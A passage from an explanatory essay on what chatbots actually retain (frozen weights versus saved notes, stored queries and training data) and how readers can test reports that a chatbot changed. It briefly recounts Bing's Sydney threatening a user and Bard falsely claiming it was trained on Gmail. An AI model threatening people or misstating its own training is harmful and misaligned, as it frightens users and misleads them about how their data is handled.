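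A company could therefore arrive at much the same ban for a bad reason or a good one, but the reason matters when it considers lifting the ban. No contract could help if models really memorised everything immediately, but if the danger lies in stored queries and later training, the company can negotiate over both. Willison notes that large customers can sign contracts that fix the terms, though he thinks the misconception makes such promises harder to believe. People who think a chatbot remembers what it is told, as a friend remembers gossip he was asked to disregard, will assume that an opt-out is a lie.

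The opposite error can be just as harmful. Suppose Nadia's accountant reads that a chatbot's weights are frozen and concludes that it can't retain anything. He pastes her staff's salaries into a chat on his personal account, with memory and the training setting both on. The model doesn't change that afternoon, but the provider now has the salaries in its records. The software may also save a note that turns up while he is working for another client, and the developer may use the chat to train a later model.

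Legislators could make either error. Models already forget each conversation when it closes, so a law requiring chatbots to do this would achieve little unless it also covered saved notes, stored queries and training data. Requiring developers to test models in long conversations before release would be more useful against behaviour like Sydney's. If such failures are rare, the tests would need to include a very large number of conversations.

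### Checking a report

Most readers can't test a developer's claims about its chatbot, but they can look at what a reporter or user checked before saying the chatbot had changed.

A full transcript shows whether the user led the chatbot to a startling reply. Without the rest of the conversation, a reader can't tell what caused the reply, even if it is genuine. Even a full transcript leaves out the system prompt and any saved notes, and it may be missing text that the software removed. For example, Bing's threats disappeared from the chat soon after it wrote them, but Lazar had made a screen recording.

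If the behaviour recurs in a new chat, the original conversation isn't needed to produce it, but the cause could still be a saved note, a web page, the system prompt or the weights. If it doesn't recur, the original conversation probably played a part, though one attempt proves little. A behaviour that occurs in 30% of new chats will be absent from three in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

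The tester should repeat this with memory, custom instructions and search switched off. If the behaviour continues and her own message isn't prompting it, it most likely comes from the system prompt or the weights. If it stops, it depended on something in the notes or the retrieved pages, though the model may still be part of the cause. Von Hagen's tweet gave Bing the facts about him, but another model might have read the same tweet and responded kindly.

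Another user can then send the same messages from a different account. If she gets the same result, the first user's relationship with the chatbot isn't needed to explain it, though a change that affected all users might be. If she repeatedly gets a different result, something stored for the first account is a likely cause.

All these comparisons assume that both chats used the same version of the model, which outsiders usually can't confirm. If the developer confirms that the weights didn't change, a change in behaviour must come from something else, such as new instructions. If the weights did change, that may be the cause, but the developer may also have rewritten the system prompt on the same day.

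If a chatbot behaved the same way before the event that supposedly changed it, as Sydney did in November 2022, the event didn't start the behaviour, though it might have made it more frequent. The lack of an earlier example is much weaker evidence that the event caused the behaviour, since a rare failure can go unnoticed for a long time when few people are looking for it.

Asking the chatbot cannot replace any of these checks. In March 2023, when asked how it had been trained, Google's chatbot Bard replied that its training data included Gmail. Google firmly denied this. Willison (2023), in *It’s infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, called the claim "a complete fabrication" but sympathised with the people it had frightened. They couldn't tell from the reply that the claim was false, because a true reply would have read much the same.
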